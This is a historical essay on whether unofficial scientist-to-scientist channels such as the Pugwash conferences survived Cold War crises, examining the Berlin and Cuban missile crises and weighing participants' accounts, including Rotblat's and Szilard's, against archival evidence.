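# Whether scientist-to-scientist channels survive great-power crises

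## What scientist-to-scientist channels are and what survival means

A scientist-to-scientist channel is an unofficial line of contact between researchers in rival states, who use it to talk about dangers that their governments find hard to discuss directly. The best-known examples date from the Cold War, when American, Soviet and European scientists talked privately about nuclear weapons at conferences, through their national academies and in small study groups. Historians are still unsure how much those talks achieved. The question has become practical again because senior Western and Chinese AI scientists now hold similar meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and a crisis over Taiwan could end them.

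### Tracks and back channels

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, governments talk to governments, as they did in the United Nations disarmament talks that broke down in London in 1957. Track II brings together outside experts only. At the Dartmouth Conference, for example, well-connected private citizens from the United States and the Soviet Union met for informal discussions for more than thirty years, according to a report from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Track 1.5 mixes outside experts with officials who attend in a private capacity. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, uses the same categories and cites the Oslo negotiations between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track II and ended as Track I.

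The boundaries between tracks are blurry in practice. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who served as presidential science adviser, went to meetings of the Pugwash conferences, the East–West gatherings of scientists that began in 1957. A Pugwash session attended by a serving adviser is Track 1.5, regardless of how it is billed. The historian John Krige, one of the reviewers in *Article Review Forum No. 852* by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), doubts that it mattered whether Wiesner came privately or officially, since he would have taken much the same line either way.

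The term "Track Two" is also newer than most of the events described here. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined it in 1981, as Jones (2015) recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. Montville wanted to persuade colleagues who considered private talks irrelevant or a nuisance. That attitude has a long history in Washington. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for American citizens to deal with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States without official authority. Officials may therefore be suspicious of a scientist who returns from a Track Two meeting before they consider what the scientist has to report.

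A back channel is a private route for messages to the other side's leaders outside normal diplomacy. During the Nixon administration, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, held secret meetings that became the main forum for candid talk between the superpowers. Moss notes in *Circumventing the Foreign Policy Bureaucracy* that these meetings often shut out the State Department. Both men were officials, but a private citizen can do the same job. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes how Norman Cousins, an American who had spent hours talking with Nikita Khrushchev, became a go-between for Khrushchev and President Kennedy during the nuclear test ban negotiations.

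USIP applies "back channel" loosely to all Track 1.5 and Track II talks, which obscures a difference that matters in a crisis. The tracks describe who is talking. A Track II meeting works as a back channel only if somebody tells a leader what was said there, and after many such meetings nobody passes anything on.

### How Pugwash began

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a far larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, and one of them died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Britain who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, analysed the radioactivity and concluded that the new type of bomb would spread fallout on a huge scale. Rotblat recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that he shared this finding with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell drafted a warning, Albert Einstein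 signed it shortly before his death, and Russell read it at a press conference in London on 9 July 1955. The warning, known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, had eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates. They warned that the survival of the human race was in doubt and called on scientists to hold a conference on how to avert the danger.

Such a meeting had been impossible under Stalin. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, began preparing one soon after Stalin's death in 1953, and by 1955 they had an agenda. India seemed the natural host. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host the meeting, and the organisers sent out invitations to a meeting in New Delhi in December 1956.

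Britain, France and Israel then attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis, and in the same weeks Soviet troops put down the Hungarian uprising. Russell cancelled the meeting. Some accounts blame Suez alone, but Rotblat names both events. In his telling, the organisers made the decision themselves because they judged the situation too unstable, and no government had to forbid anyone to travel. This was the first time a crisis stopped the channel. When the organisers took up the plan again, they no longer had Indian support.

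Within days of the Manifesto, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had written offering to pay for a conference at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell's group cabled to ask whether the offer still stood, and in July 1957, seven months late, 22 scientists from ten countries met there. They worked from the 1955 agenda, which covered the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control and the responsibilities of scientists. The crisis had delayed the conference and forced it to move, but apparently changed little of substance. Without a second host, the damage might have been much greater, since the group had not yet held a meeting and had few habits of working together to fall back on.

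Rotblat and his colleagues thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants decided unanimously to continue, and a Continuing Committee of five, including Russell and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn, took on organising further conferences. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, list the aims the scientists set themselves: to influence governments, to keep scientists in communication with each other, and to educate the public.

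A second line of contact opened in 1959 between the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS), a private body that advises the government, and the Academy of Sciences of the USSR, a state body. This interacademy exchange consisted of visits and workshops, and the Communist Party controlled the Soviet side.

### Why scientists, and the objection to them

Rotblat attributed the success of the first meeting to its participants. About 70 per cent were physicists. They knew one another personally or through each other's papers, trusted each other's integrity, and were used to arguing from facts. Much of arms control is also technical. For example, whether a country can detect a hidden bomb test depends partly on instruments, and physicists from hostile states can work on that problem together.

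Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, are more sceptical. They call the "common language of science" a myth, though one that Pugwash could not do without. Delegates never managed to set aside their national loyalties, and they postured along bloc lines at every meeting, especially during crises. But believing they belonged to one community perhaps preserved enough goodwill for them to return after a bad conference. If so, the myth mattered most for the channel's survival.

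Governments could also deny responsibility for what scientists said. Scientists attended as individuals, the organisers kept the press out of the working sessions, and nobody could attribute a remark to a named speaker afterwards. History News Network's *The Long History of Members of Congress Talking Directly with U.S. Adversaries* says back channels in general are appealing because governments can easily disavow them. If a physicist suggests an idea over dinner and the other side reacts badly, no government has made an offer. But the listener cannot be sure that anyone in government supports the idea.

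That is why scientists' standing with their own governments mattered so much, and the Soviet side had the advantage. Officials in London and Washington distrusted Rotblat and Rabinowitch, who often had to rely on better-connected colleagues, while the leading Soviet members had direct links to the Kremlin. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": scientists in a centralised dictatorship could reach top leaders more easily than scientists in a democracy, who were freer to criticise but had less chance of being heard.

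The same closeness drew a standing objection that little could be learned from people who were not free to say what they thought. Kraft and Sachse describe how the Soviet state chose its delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Rotblat replied that the Soviet Academy sent its best scientists, and that they were not afraid to depart from official policy. His main evidence is a story from 1960, when Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to join a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat saw the congress as propaganda and got the request turned down, and Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly. The story is plausible, but it describes a private conversation and comes from Rotblat himself, whose judgement it vindicates.

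Western delegates were not entirely independent either. Evangelista and colleagues point out that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one government advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

China is the harder case. Gordon Barrett, whose research Krige discusses in the same forum, found that the Chinese Communist Party cared far more about a delegate's political suitability than about scientific knowledge. Barrett thinks China took part in Pugwash partly to hide its nuclear ambitions, and withdrew when its first bomb test, in 1964, made them impossible to hide. Krige objects that other countries had national strategies too, and that Barrett offers no evidence that the other delegates were deceived.

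How damaging this is depends on the channel's purpose. A briefed delegate is a poor partner for an honest exchange of personal views. But the briefing and debriefing connected the conference to the Soviet state, which made them useful for finding out what Moscow would tolerate or for getting a point to Soviet officials. Barrett's reading of the Chinese case suggests that a government may also use such a connection to mislead.

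### Contact, access and use

A channel can survive a crisis in some senses but not others. Contact survives if people on the two sides still meet or exchange messages, access survives if they can still reach officials who make decisions, and use survives if a government acts on what they pass on. In *Talking to the Enemy*, a RAND study of Track II talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Kaye draws a similar distinction between whether the talks changed how participants thought about security and whether they influenced official policy.

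Suppose twelve missile engineers from two rival countries meet every spring in Geneva. After a naval clash brings the countries close to war, all twelve still meet, and they agree on a sensible plan for each side to warn the other before test launches. But one delegation's usual contact, a deputy foreign minister, has lost her job, and her successor does not return calls. The other delegation files its report with a department that has no say in the crisis. The group has passed the test of contact but failed the test of access. It also fails the test of use, because neither government acts on the plan. If the new deputy minister had read the plan and shelved it, the group would have kept its access but still failed the test of use.

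Judging fairly whether a channel survived a crisis also requires knowing how much access to officials it had beforehand, because a group cannot lose access it never had. That access usually has to be arranged. USIP stresses what practitioners call transfer, meaning the confidential briefings and memos through which participants pass ideas to officials. When relations turn hostile, these briefings and memos can stop even though the meetings continue.

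Some historians would accept a weaker standard. Kraft and Sachse find influence so hard to trace that they suggest looking at other signs, and they mention Pugwash's longevity as a possible measure of its usefulness. Longevity is some evidence of usefulness, since governments could have stopped their people from attending. But it is mainly evidence of contact, because the twelve engineers could also go on meeting for thirty years on the same terms.

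Indirect influence is a better argument. Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence on policy and influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. A change in the climate of opinion can matter a great deal over ten years, but it is little help in a two-week crisis unless the officials in charge had already absorbed the ideas.

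### Why participants' accounts need checking

Contact is easier to document than access or use, because attendance lists and letters survive. Evidence of access and use often depends on one person's recollection, and for Pugwash that person is very often Rotblat. He was its secretary general until 1973 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Lodovica Clavarino remarks in the review forum that he also wrote many of the works on the organisation. Rotblat writes that Pugwash kept up its informal link while the Vietnam and Afghanistan crises interrupted official relations. This is a claim about contact, but a reader can easily take it as a claim about access and use as well.

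Participants' accounts of Pugwash's founding leave out some important details. Rotblat mentions the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie only as a signatory of the Manifesto and a declared Communist, but Kraft and colleagues report that Russell worked out the text in close cooperation with him. The well-known figure of 22 participants excludes Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who attended the 1957 meeting and stands in the group photograph. The organisers left him out of the count so that the gathering would look more centrist. They had reason to worry, since American critics were quick to call Pugwash a Communist front. Participants can also be more reliable than historians. Kraft and Sachse place Russell's press conference in London's Guildhall, whereas Rotblat, who chaired it, says it was in Caxton Hall.

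Archives are of limited help because the Pugwash leaders preferred to settle delicate business in person or by telephone, the minutes of their committee are often little more than a list of agenda items, and many government papers on nuclear weapons remain classified. The lack of a record therefore does not show that a message never arrived. A participant's memory of handing over a message is also not enough to establish that it was used.

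The best check is to compare both sides' records of the same conversation. This is possible for the Kissinger–Dobrynin meetings because in 2007 the State Department published a volume of 380 documents that includes American and Soviet records of the talks, according to the National Security Archive. The scientists' channels have no record this complete. Evangelista came closest in the 1990s, when he gained access to the files of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. He particularly valued a 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group. But Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had reason to make the conferences sound useful.

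## The Berlin crisis: the Moscow and Stowe conferences, 1960–61

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to leave West Berlin, which he wanted to turn into a demilitarised free city. He let the deadline pass, but made a similar demand when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. East Germans were meanwhile escaping through Berlin in growing numbers, and on 13 August 1961 the East German government closed the border and began building the Wall. On 1 September the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear bomb, ending a pause in testing that it, the United States and Britain had observed since 1958. Four days later eleven Soviet delegates met American scientists at Stowe, in Vermont, for the first of two consecutive Pugwash conferences.

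The channel had come closer to breaking a year earlier, when Pugwash was trying to meet in Moscow.

### Why the Moscow conference came late

The organisers planned the Moscow conference for April 1960, but it did not open until late November. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, traces the delay to the American side. The April date fell through because too few Americans with good government connections had accepted to match the Soviet delegation. The next date, in September, was in the middle of the US presidential campaign. By then the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which led to the collapse of the Paris summit, and an RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft over the Barents Sea on 1 July. Several Americans withdrew, and Rotblat postponed the conference again.

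Sachse suggests that a conference in April might have cleared up technical disagreements about monitoring a test ban and so helped the Paris summit. The conference probably would have made no difference, since the summit broke down over the U-2 incident before the leaders could discuss the test ban.

Jerome Wiesner explained the second postponement to Alexander Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, at a hurried meeting in London on 10 September. He said American scientists feared attacks at home if they went to Moscow during the campaign. He also argued that the talks should continue in times of stress, and he was still willing to go himself. Topchiev was bewildered. He kept assuring his colleagues that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard, which made the Americans more nervous.

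In 1956 the organisers had called off the New Delhi meeting because the world seemed too unstable. In 1960 the Soviet scientists were ready to meet, and the Americans were free to travel but feared for their reputations.

Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had hosted the first conference, made that fear worse. He had also paid for the second conference, and he gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that private donors contributed to the third. His Cleveland office typed the papers and mailed out the proceedings. But he also ran his own retreats under the Pugwash name and praised Khrushchev freely to reporters. On 19 May 1960, Khrushchev delayed his flight to East Berlin to chat with Eaton and his wife in front of the cameras, a day after insulting President Eisenhower at a press conference in Paris. On 1 July, the day the Soviets shot down the RB-47, Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in the village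 of Pugwash before a crowd of about 5,000. Senator Thomas Dodd threatened him with the Logan Act.

In September a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that his Pugwash scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department refused to admit Chinese physicists. The three American members of the Continuing Committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor set their agendas, and that he would not be paying for any more of them.

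The Soviet members saw much less wrong with Eaton. Topchiev pointed out that without him there would have been no meetings. They gave way because they wanted to reach decision-makers in Washington and could see that Eaton was an obstacle. Both sides agreed to keep the conferences private and to issue no publicity without consulting the committee. In Moscow, the hosts controlled the press and kept him quiet.

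The scientists gave up a patron with unusually easy access to Khrushchev to improve their standing in Washington. Sachse thinks their later success depended on this decision, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Kennedy's victory in November, which brought people who already knew Pugwash into the White House.

### Szilard in Moscow, and the captured airmen

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, pursued informal talks between American and Soviet scientists before the 1960 presidential election was decided. From a hospital in New York, he corresponded about the talks with Khrushchev and then with Topchiev. He gave copies of the correspondence to William Foster, an adviser to Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate. In letters on the notepaper of his employer, the chemical company Olin Mathieson (1960), Foster told Szilard that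 he had reported to Nixon and recommended such talks, provided the small American group was chosen wisely. In October, Khrushchev met Szilard in New York for two hours, although his staff had set aside only fifteen minutes.

Szilard checked out of hospital and flew to the Moscow conference. He stayed for about a month afterwards, because in his experience Soviet colleagues said what they believed only in private. Over tea, Evgenii Fedorov of the Soviet Academy told him that disarmament would pay for housing in Moscow and for twenty dams in Africa on the scale of Aswan.

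Szilard also noticed that none of his Soviet colleagues brought up nuclear testing, although some had been passionate about it two years before. In early 1961, friends in Washington hoped to hear from him that Moscow would accept a reasonable test ban, but he had serious doubts. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September. The channel seems to have produced information that a government could have used. But Szilard's account comes from a speech (reprinted in the same file as the Olin Mathieson letters) that he gave after the tests had resumed, when it was much easier to see what the silence had meant.

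According to a better-known story about the Moscow conference, Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, who both soon joined Kennedy's staff, talked with a Soviet deputy foreign minister about the two RB-47 survivors held prisoner by the Soviets. Khrushchev released the two men just after Kennedy took office. If the talk led to their release, it would be a striking example of a government acting on what scientists had passed on.

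Sachse credits Wiesner and Rostow with the first contact between the coming administration and the Soviet government, but does not mention the airmen. She also places the contact before Kennedy's election, but the Moscow conference opened almost three weeks after the election.

Khrushchev already knew before the scientists' conference that Washington wanted the men back. In a Soviet record, *Minutes of the conversation between Comrade N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1960), the ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, raises their captivity with him on 8 September, more than two months earlier. Khrushchev also made the offer of release to Thompson. According to Time's *The Cold War*, he attached three conditions, including simultaneous announcements in both capitals and a public American statement on spy flights.

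Wiesner and Rostow could have told the Soviets that the next president cared about the airmen and would treat their release as a fresh start, which Thompson could not say while he was still working for Eisenhower. The conversation is plausible, and if it happened, it shows that the scientists had access to a senior Soviet official. It is weak evidence that the Soviets used what the scientists told them, because Khrushchev had his own reasons for waiting. He later boasted to Kennedy that he had held the men until after the election to avoid helping Nixon.

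### Stowe, September 1961

The first Stowe conference, from 5 to 9 September, dealt with scientific cooperation, and the second, from 11 to 16 September, with disarmament and world security. The same eleven Soviet names appear on both lists of participants, which survive among Szilard's conference papers, *The Seventh International Conference on Science and World Affairs* (1961). Topchiev led the group, which included the physicist Igor Tamm and Nikolai Talensky, a general who wrote on nuclear strategy. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB's man in the delegation, came as an observer. Moscow had not recalled anyone because of the Wall or the tests.

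The Americans sent people to the second conference whom a government would listen to. Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Panofsky were leading physicists who had long advised on test detection. George Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser until January. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was a consultant to the Kennedy White House. Britain sent Solly Zuckerman of the Ministry of Defence as an observer, and William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, was a full participant. The presence of such officials made it a Track 1.5 meeting.

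Rabinowitch had wanted this kind of conference since at least 1959, when he told Rotblat that private meetings needed people whom governments trusted. He mentioned the British geophysicist Edward Bullard and Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, and said the meetings could do without campaigners like Linus Pauling. Bullard and Katz both attended the disarmament conference in 1961. Pauling attended the conference on scientific cooperation but is not on the list for the disarmament conference, and Eaton is not on either list.

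The two academies also kept up their own contact. NAS president Detlev Bronk observed the first Stowe conference, and the academies renewed their exchange agreement in 1961, though that has little bearing on whether anyone could discuss Berlin.

The discussions at Stowe were unpleasant. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, cites a letter Rotblat wrote within a week of the second conference, calling it embittered and fractious. In a public statement he proposed on 15 September, the day the United States resumed its own testing underground, Szilard described the same discussions as friendly. Rotblat's private letter is the better guide to the mood, since Szilard was drafting words for both delegations to sign. Even so, Szilard had to write that the conference had examined the causes of the worsening situation that led to the new tests and had reached no consensus. The Americans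 evidently did not accept the Soviet explanation, but they did not walk out over it.

In the rest of his draft, Szilard warned that nations might stumble into a war none of them wanted, and appealed for a political settlement in Europe. It is unclear whether the conference adopted any of it.

Szilard took the danger of war seriously enough to plan for one. In another statement he proposed that Washington and Moscow divide every American and Soviet city of more than 100,000 people among about ten lists. On each list, the American and Soviet cities would hold equal shares of their countries' urban populations. Either government could then promise to spare the cities on a list as long as the other side did the same. If a city was bombed, only the cities on its list would lose protection. Szilard drew up a provisional set of lists himself, and he wanted local commanders to have the lists too,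 in case their governments lost control of the war.

### Szilard's plan for Berlin

In his main paper at Stowe, Szilard tried to settle the crisis itself. He started from the claim that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a stable Europe, and that Germany threatened that stability whether or not it stayed divided. If the division became permanent, an uprising in East Germany could bring in Soviet troops on one side and West German troops on the other. If the country reunited, Germans would probably want back the territory they had lost to Poland. He concluded that no settlement would be completely safe, but that waiting would make things worse.

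He proposed a package of eleven points:

- Both German states would gain recognition and seats in the United Nations, and would be free to form a federation.
- The four occupying powers would accept the Oder–Neisse line as Poland's western border.
- Neither German state, nor Poland or Czechoslovakia, would make nuclear weapons or control anyone else's.
- East and West Berlin would each become a free city, neutral like Austria, with free movement between them. After ten years their inhabitants could vote on joining East Germany.

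Free movement between the two Berlins was the difficult part, because East Germany had built the Wall to stop people leaving. Szilard suggested that East Germany shift its capital to Leipzig or Dresden and move certain railway junctions out of East Berlin. It could then control who entered East Berlin from the rest of the country, and would not need to control who crossed from there into West Berlin.

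People could still emigrate legally, up to a limit of 3 per cent a year for each category of migrant. East Germany had about 17 million inhabitants and was losing roughly 200,000 a year, so 3 per cent of the whole population would have exceeded the actual outflow. The limit would have mattered mainly for particular professions, such as doctors and engineers, whose loss would have hurt the regime most. Szilard also proposed elevated highways linking each free city to West Germany and to Poland. The city would have sovereignty over the road surface, while East Germany would retain sovereignty over the underpasses and the airspace above.

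One objection to the package is that the people most affected had no part in it. Konrad Adenauer's government in Bonn refused to recognise East Germany, and nobody from East Germany was at Stowe. Szilard himself believed Moscow would accept the package only after the two sides had agreed on their long-term aims for Europe, and he doubted ordinary bargaining could produce it.

No government took up the plan. The surviving copy has a blank where the conference number should go, so it is not certain that the organisers circulated it. East Berlin remained the East German capital, and the Wall stood until 1989. West Germany did accept the Oder–Neisse line in 1970, and both German states joined the United Nations in 1973, but there is no sign that Szilard's paper influenced either event.

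### The Europeans and the German question

The only German at Stowe was Gerd Burkhardt, a West German physicist who thought the Wall proved that Adenauer's policy had failed. Heinz Barwich, an East German physicist, was due to attend but never arrived. Kraft leaves open whether NATO travel rules or his own government stopped him. The historian Paul Maddrell, whom she cites, thinks it was his government, which suspected him of spying. Barwich was already passing information to the CIA.

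European scientists had their own forum for these questions, the European Pugwash Group. It dates from the spring of 1959, more than two years before the Wall, though it is sometimes taken for a response to the Berlin crisis. Ten to fifteen scientists, at first all from Western Europe, met in Geneva about twice a year, and two wealthy Americans paid the costs. The group began by raising funds and advising on how to set up national groups. From 1961 its members invited colleagues from Eastern Europe and the non-aligned countries, and the German question gradually became their main subject.

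The delegates at Stowe had proposed an international science centre and a Pugwash conference in Berlin. Burkhardt was enthusiastic. His colleague Werner Kliefoth sounded out officials in Bonn and told Rotblat in November 1962 that the centre was impossible, because it needed the consent of both German governments and one did not recognise the other. By then the Western allies' travel office in Berlin had also stopped East German scientists from reaching that year's London conference.

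Kliefoth suggested that scientists from other countries invite East and West Germans to meet on neutral ground. In March 1963, sixteen scientists from twelve countries met in Geneva to discuss reducing the military confrontation in Central Europe. Burkhardt and Kliefoth talked privately there with Max Steenbeck, an East German physicist who had worked on the Soviet nuclear project. Burkhardt and Steenbeck drew up five points on the German problem and turned them into papers for the next Pugwash conference. The participants also asked the Continuing Committee to choose places that East Germans could reach, and for the next few years it mostly did.

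The crisis brought about this gain in contact, but slowly. The Geneva talks took place nineteen months after the Wall went up, and Kraft could not establish whether they affected either German government.

### What reached the White House

The scientists had better access to Washington at the end of the crisis than at the beginning, largely because of Kennedy's election. Wiesner was now the president's science adviser and Rostow was the deputy national security adviser. Had Nixon won, the scientists would still have had Foster's goodwill and Szilard's letters, but much less access. British officials, who had once dismissed the conferences as communist front gatherings, asked the physicist John Cockcroft to pick a reliable team for Moscow, and Cockcroft went to Stowe as well.

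The best evidence that a conversation at Stowe reached the people handling the crisis is the JFK Library's catalogue entry for its *Staff memoranda* file of September and October 1961. The file contains papers exchanged by Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and one of their subjects is a conversation about Berlin between Kissinger and Soviet delegates at the Pugwash conference. Kissinger was in Washington only a day or two a week, but Kempe (2011), in *Berlin 1961*, places him at the centre of the struggle to shape Kennedy's thinking on the city. The Soviet delegates therefore got their views into the White House within weeks of the Wall going up, through someone whose job was to advise on Berlin.

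The catalogue entry does not show whether the conversation changed anyone's mind. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962* notes that little documentation was found even of how American officials discussed the closing of the border, so the conversation may have had an effect that left no visible record. Still, no American or Soviet decision on Berlin is known to have come out of Stowe, and the case fails the test of use.

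The Kennedys also had a faster route to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met repeatedly in 1961 with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as a journalist. When American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the Berlin border in late October, Kennedy apparently sent a message to Moscow through Bolshakov, and the tanks pulled back.

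## The Cuban missile crisis: the emergency meeting that was never held

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba. He kept the news secret for six days while his advisers debated whether to bomb the sites, and on the evening of 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

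Supporters of Pugwash have long said that its scientists helped end the crisis. Rotblat wrote that he had arranged an emergency meeting of American and Soviet scientists, but that the crisis was settled before it could take place. A newspaper article went further and credited Pugwash with carrying the offer that settled the crisis.

### Cambridge and London, August and September 1962

The Pugwash channel was working well just before the crisis. About 50 people discussed disarmament at a Pugwash conference in Cambridge from 25 to 30 August, and about 200 attended another in London from 2 to 7 September. Dyson (1962) reported in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who went to both found Cambridge more pleasant and much more useful. The London conference was large because it had to elect a new Continuing Committee. It also told the committee to hold only small, specialised meetings for the next four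 or five years.

The Cambridge list has 22 Soviet names, twice as many as at Stowe the year before, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Kissinger, Penney and Zuckerman came again. Donald Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, wrote up his private conversations for a small circle of readers. His *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963) describes a lunch where General Talensky mentioned a friend who commanded a division. The friend had orders not to use his nuclear weapons without permission, but Talensky thought the friend might use them anyway if the enemy was about to destroy his division.

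Brennan asked what would happen if each weapon had a combination lock and only a distant headquarters knew the combination. Talensky answered that some clever fellow in the division would find a way round it. Two other Soviet delegates also missed the point. Lev Artsimovich, a nuclear fusion physicist, studied Brennan's sketch for a few seconds and remarked that the headquarters, which might be the White House or the Kremlin, would become an attractive target. He took the sketch home in his pocket.

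Within weeks this problem arose in Cuba, where Soviet commanders had short-range nuclear weapons and only orders from Moscow, with no locks, to stop them from firing. Nobody knows whether Artsimovich's sketch reached anyone who could have changed that, and there was hardly time to act on it.

The conferences gave no warning of the crisis. While Soviet ships were carrying troops to Cuba, Talensky was in Cambridge attacking the West for keeping bases on foreign soil. The first nuclear missiles arrived in Cuba around 8 September, the day after the London conference closed. Brennan recorded no hint of any of this. Despite his connections, Talensky may well have had no warning to pass on, since Moscow had not even told Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington.

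### Rotblat's telephone calls

In his 1972 history of the conferences, *Scientists in the Quest for Peace*, Rotblat wrote that he called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists to discuss ways out of the crisis, and that for several days he was on the telephone to Washington and Moscow almost continuously. The meeting needed approval from the highest authorities on both sides. He said he obtained it very quickly, and the scientists agreed to gather in London within a few days. The crisis ended before they could meet. Rotblat conceded that nobody could say how useful the meeting would have been, but he was impressed that Pugwash could arrange one at all.

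Much of this is believable. Only seven weeks earlier, Rotblat had seen many of the people he needed. Topchiev was vice-president of the Soviet Academy. Rotblat recalled in a 1994 interview that the Academy was powerful in those years, partly because many of its scientists did military work (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*). In Washington, Wiesner was still the president's science adviser.

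But Rotblat does not say who gave the approval. Soviet scientists could not fly to London without the state's permission, so a yes from Moscow would have been an official decision. Americans needed no such permission, so "approval" from Washington might mean that Kennedy had authorised the trip or only that Wiesner had said it sounded like a good idea. In the second case, the scientists had reached an official, but not necessarily one who was deciding what to do about Cuba.

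The story depends on Rotblat's word, as much of Pugwash's history does, and there is little to check it against. The Russell Archives at McMaster University in Canada have catalogued Russell's Pugwash correspondence for 1962 letter by letter. Rotblat wrote to him that year about a quarrel with the publicity officer, and about greetings from heads of state and thank-you letters for the London conference, but the catalogue lists nothing about an emergency meeting in October. This is weak evidence against Rotblat's account, since telephone calls would not appear in the catalogue and his own papers are in a different archive, at Churchill College, Cambridge. Topchiev, the most likely contact in Moscow, died that December.

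### The message about Turkey

In "Against the Bomb", a February 1989 article in the *Financial Times*, Elon Salmon wrote that a group of American scientists had wanted Kennedy to negotiate, and that a message went to the Russians through British colleagues in Pugwash. According to Salmon, the message offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba.

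The two governments did make a trade of this kind, and historians know a good deal about how they reached it. Rotblat gave no dates for his calls, but they almost certainly started after Kennedy's speech, which ended at about 12:30 a.m. London time on 23 October.

| October 1962 | Official and intelligence contacts | Scientists and public figures |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 | Kennedy announces the blockade and writes to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy visits Dobrynin on the 23rd. | Russell sends telegrams to both leaders. Rotblat's calls could begin. |
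| 24 | The blockade takes effect. | Moscow radio broadcasts Khrushchev's reply to Russell. |
| 25 | Kennedy and Khrushchev continue to exchange letters. | The columnist Walter Lippmann proposes trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. |
| 26 | Khrushchev privately offers to remove the missiles if Kennedy promises not to invade Cuba. A KGB officer meets the reporter John Scali. | Kennedy sends Russell a curt telegram. |
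| 27 | Khrushchev publicly demands the removal of the missiles in Turkey as well. Robert Kennedy meets Dobrynin in the evening. | Scientists may still be arranging the London meeting. |
| 28 | Khrushchev announces that he will withdraw the missiles. | The London meeting lapses. |

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had the decisive conversation on the evening of 27 October. Kennedy said the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, but the United States could not make this part of a public deal. Dobrynin's cables, which Russia released in the 1990s, show that the two men treated this as an understanding and agreed to keep it strictly secret.

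Salmon's story fits badly with this. The president told only a handful of advisers about the promise, so an American scientist who offered the trade to Moscow would not have been speaking for him. The scientist might have suggested it independently, but Lippmann had also suggested it in a newspaper column that anyone in the Soviet embassy could read. Khrushchev was also the first to make removing the missiles from Turkey a condition, in his public message on 27 October. Pugwash could have given him the idea only if a message had passed from America to Britain to Moscow within about four days, and if he had taken it more seriously than the column.

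The date of Salmon's article may help to explain it. In late January 1989, at a Moscow conference of veterans of the crisis, Kennedy's former aide Theodore Sorensen confirmed that Robert Kennedy had explicitly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey. The article appeared about two weeks later. Someone may have connected an old memory of Rotblat's telephone calls with the news from Moscow, but this is a guess.

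Both accounts could be true, since people arranging a meeting might also have discussed terms. But Rotblat would have been at the centre of any such exchange, and he did not claim in 1972 that Pugwash had carried an offer. Discretion could explain his silence about Turkey, which was still a delicate subject, although he was willing to write about approval at the highest level.

Historians also have far more sources on the missile crisis than on Berlin. Hershberg's *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Soviet and Cuban documents became available alongside newly opened American and British ones within about a decade. None of the published documents is known to mention a Pugwash message about Turkey. This does not rule one out, but if a message had changed Khrushchev's mind, some evidence of it would probably have surfaced by now.

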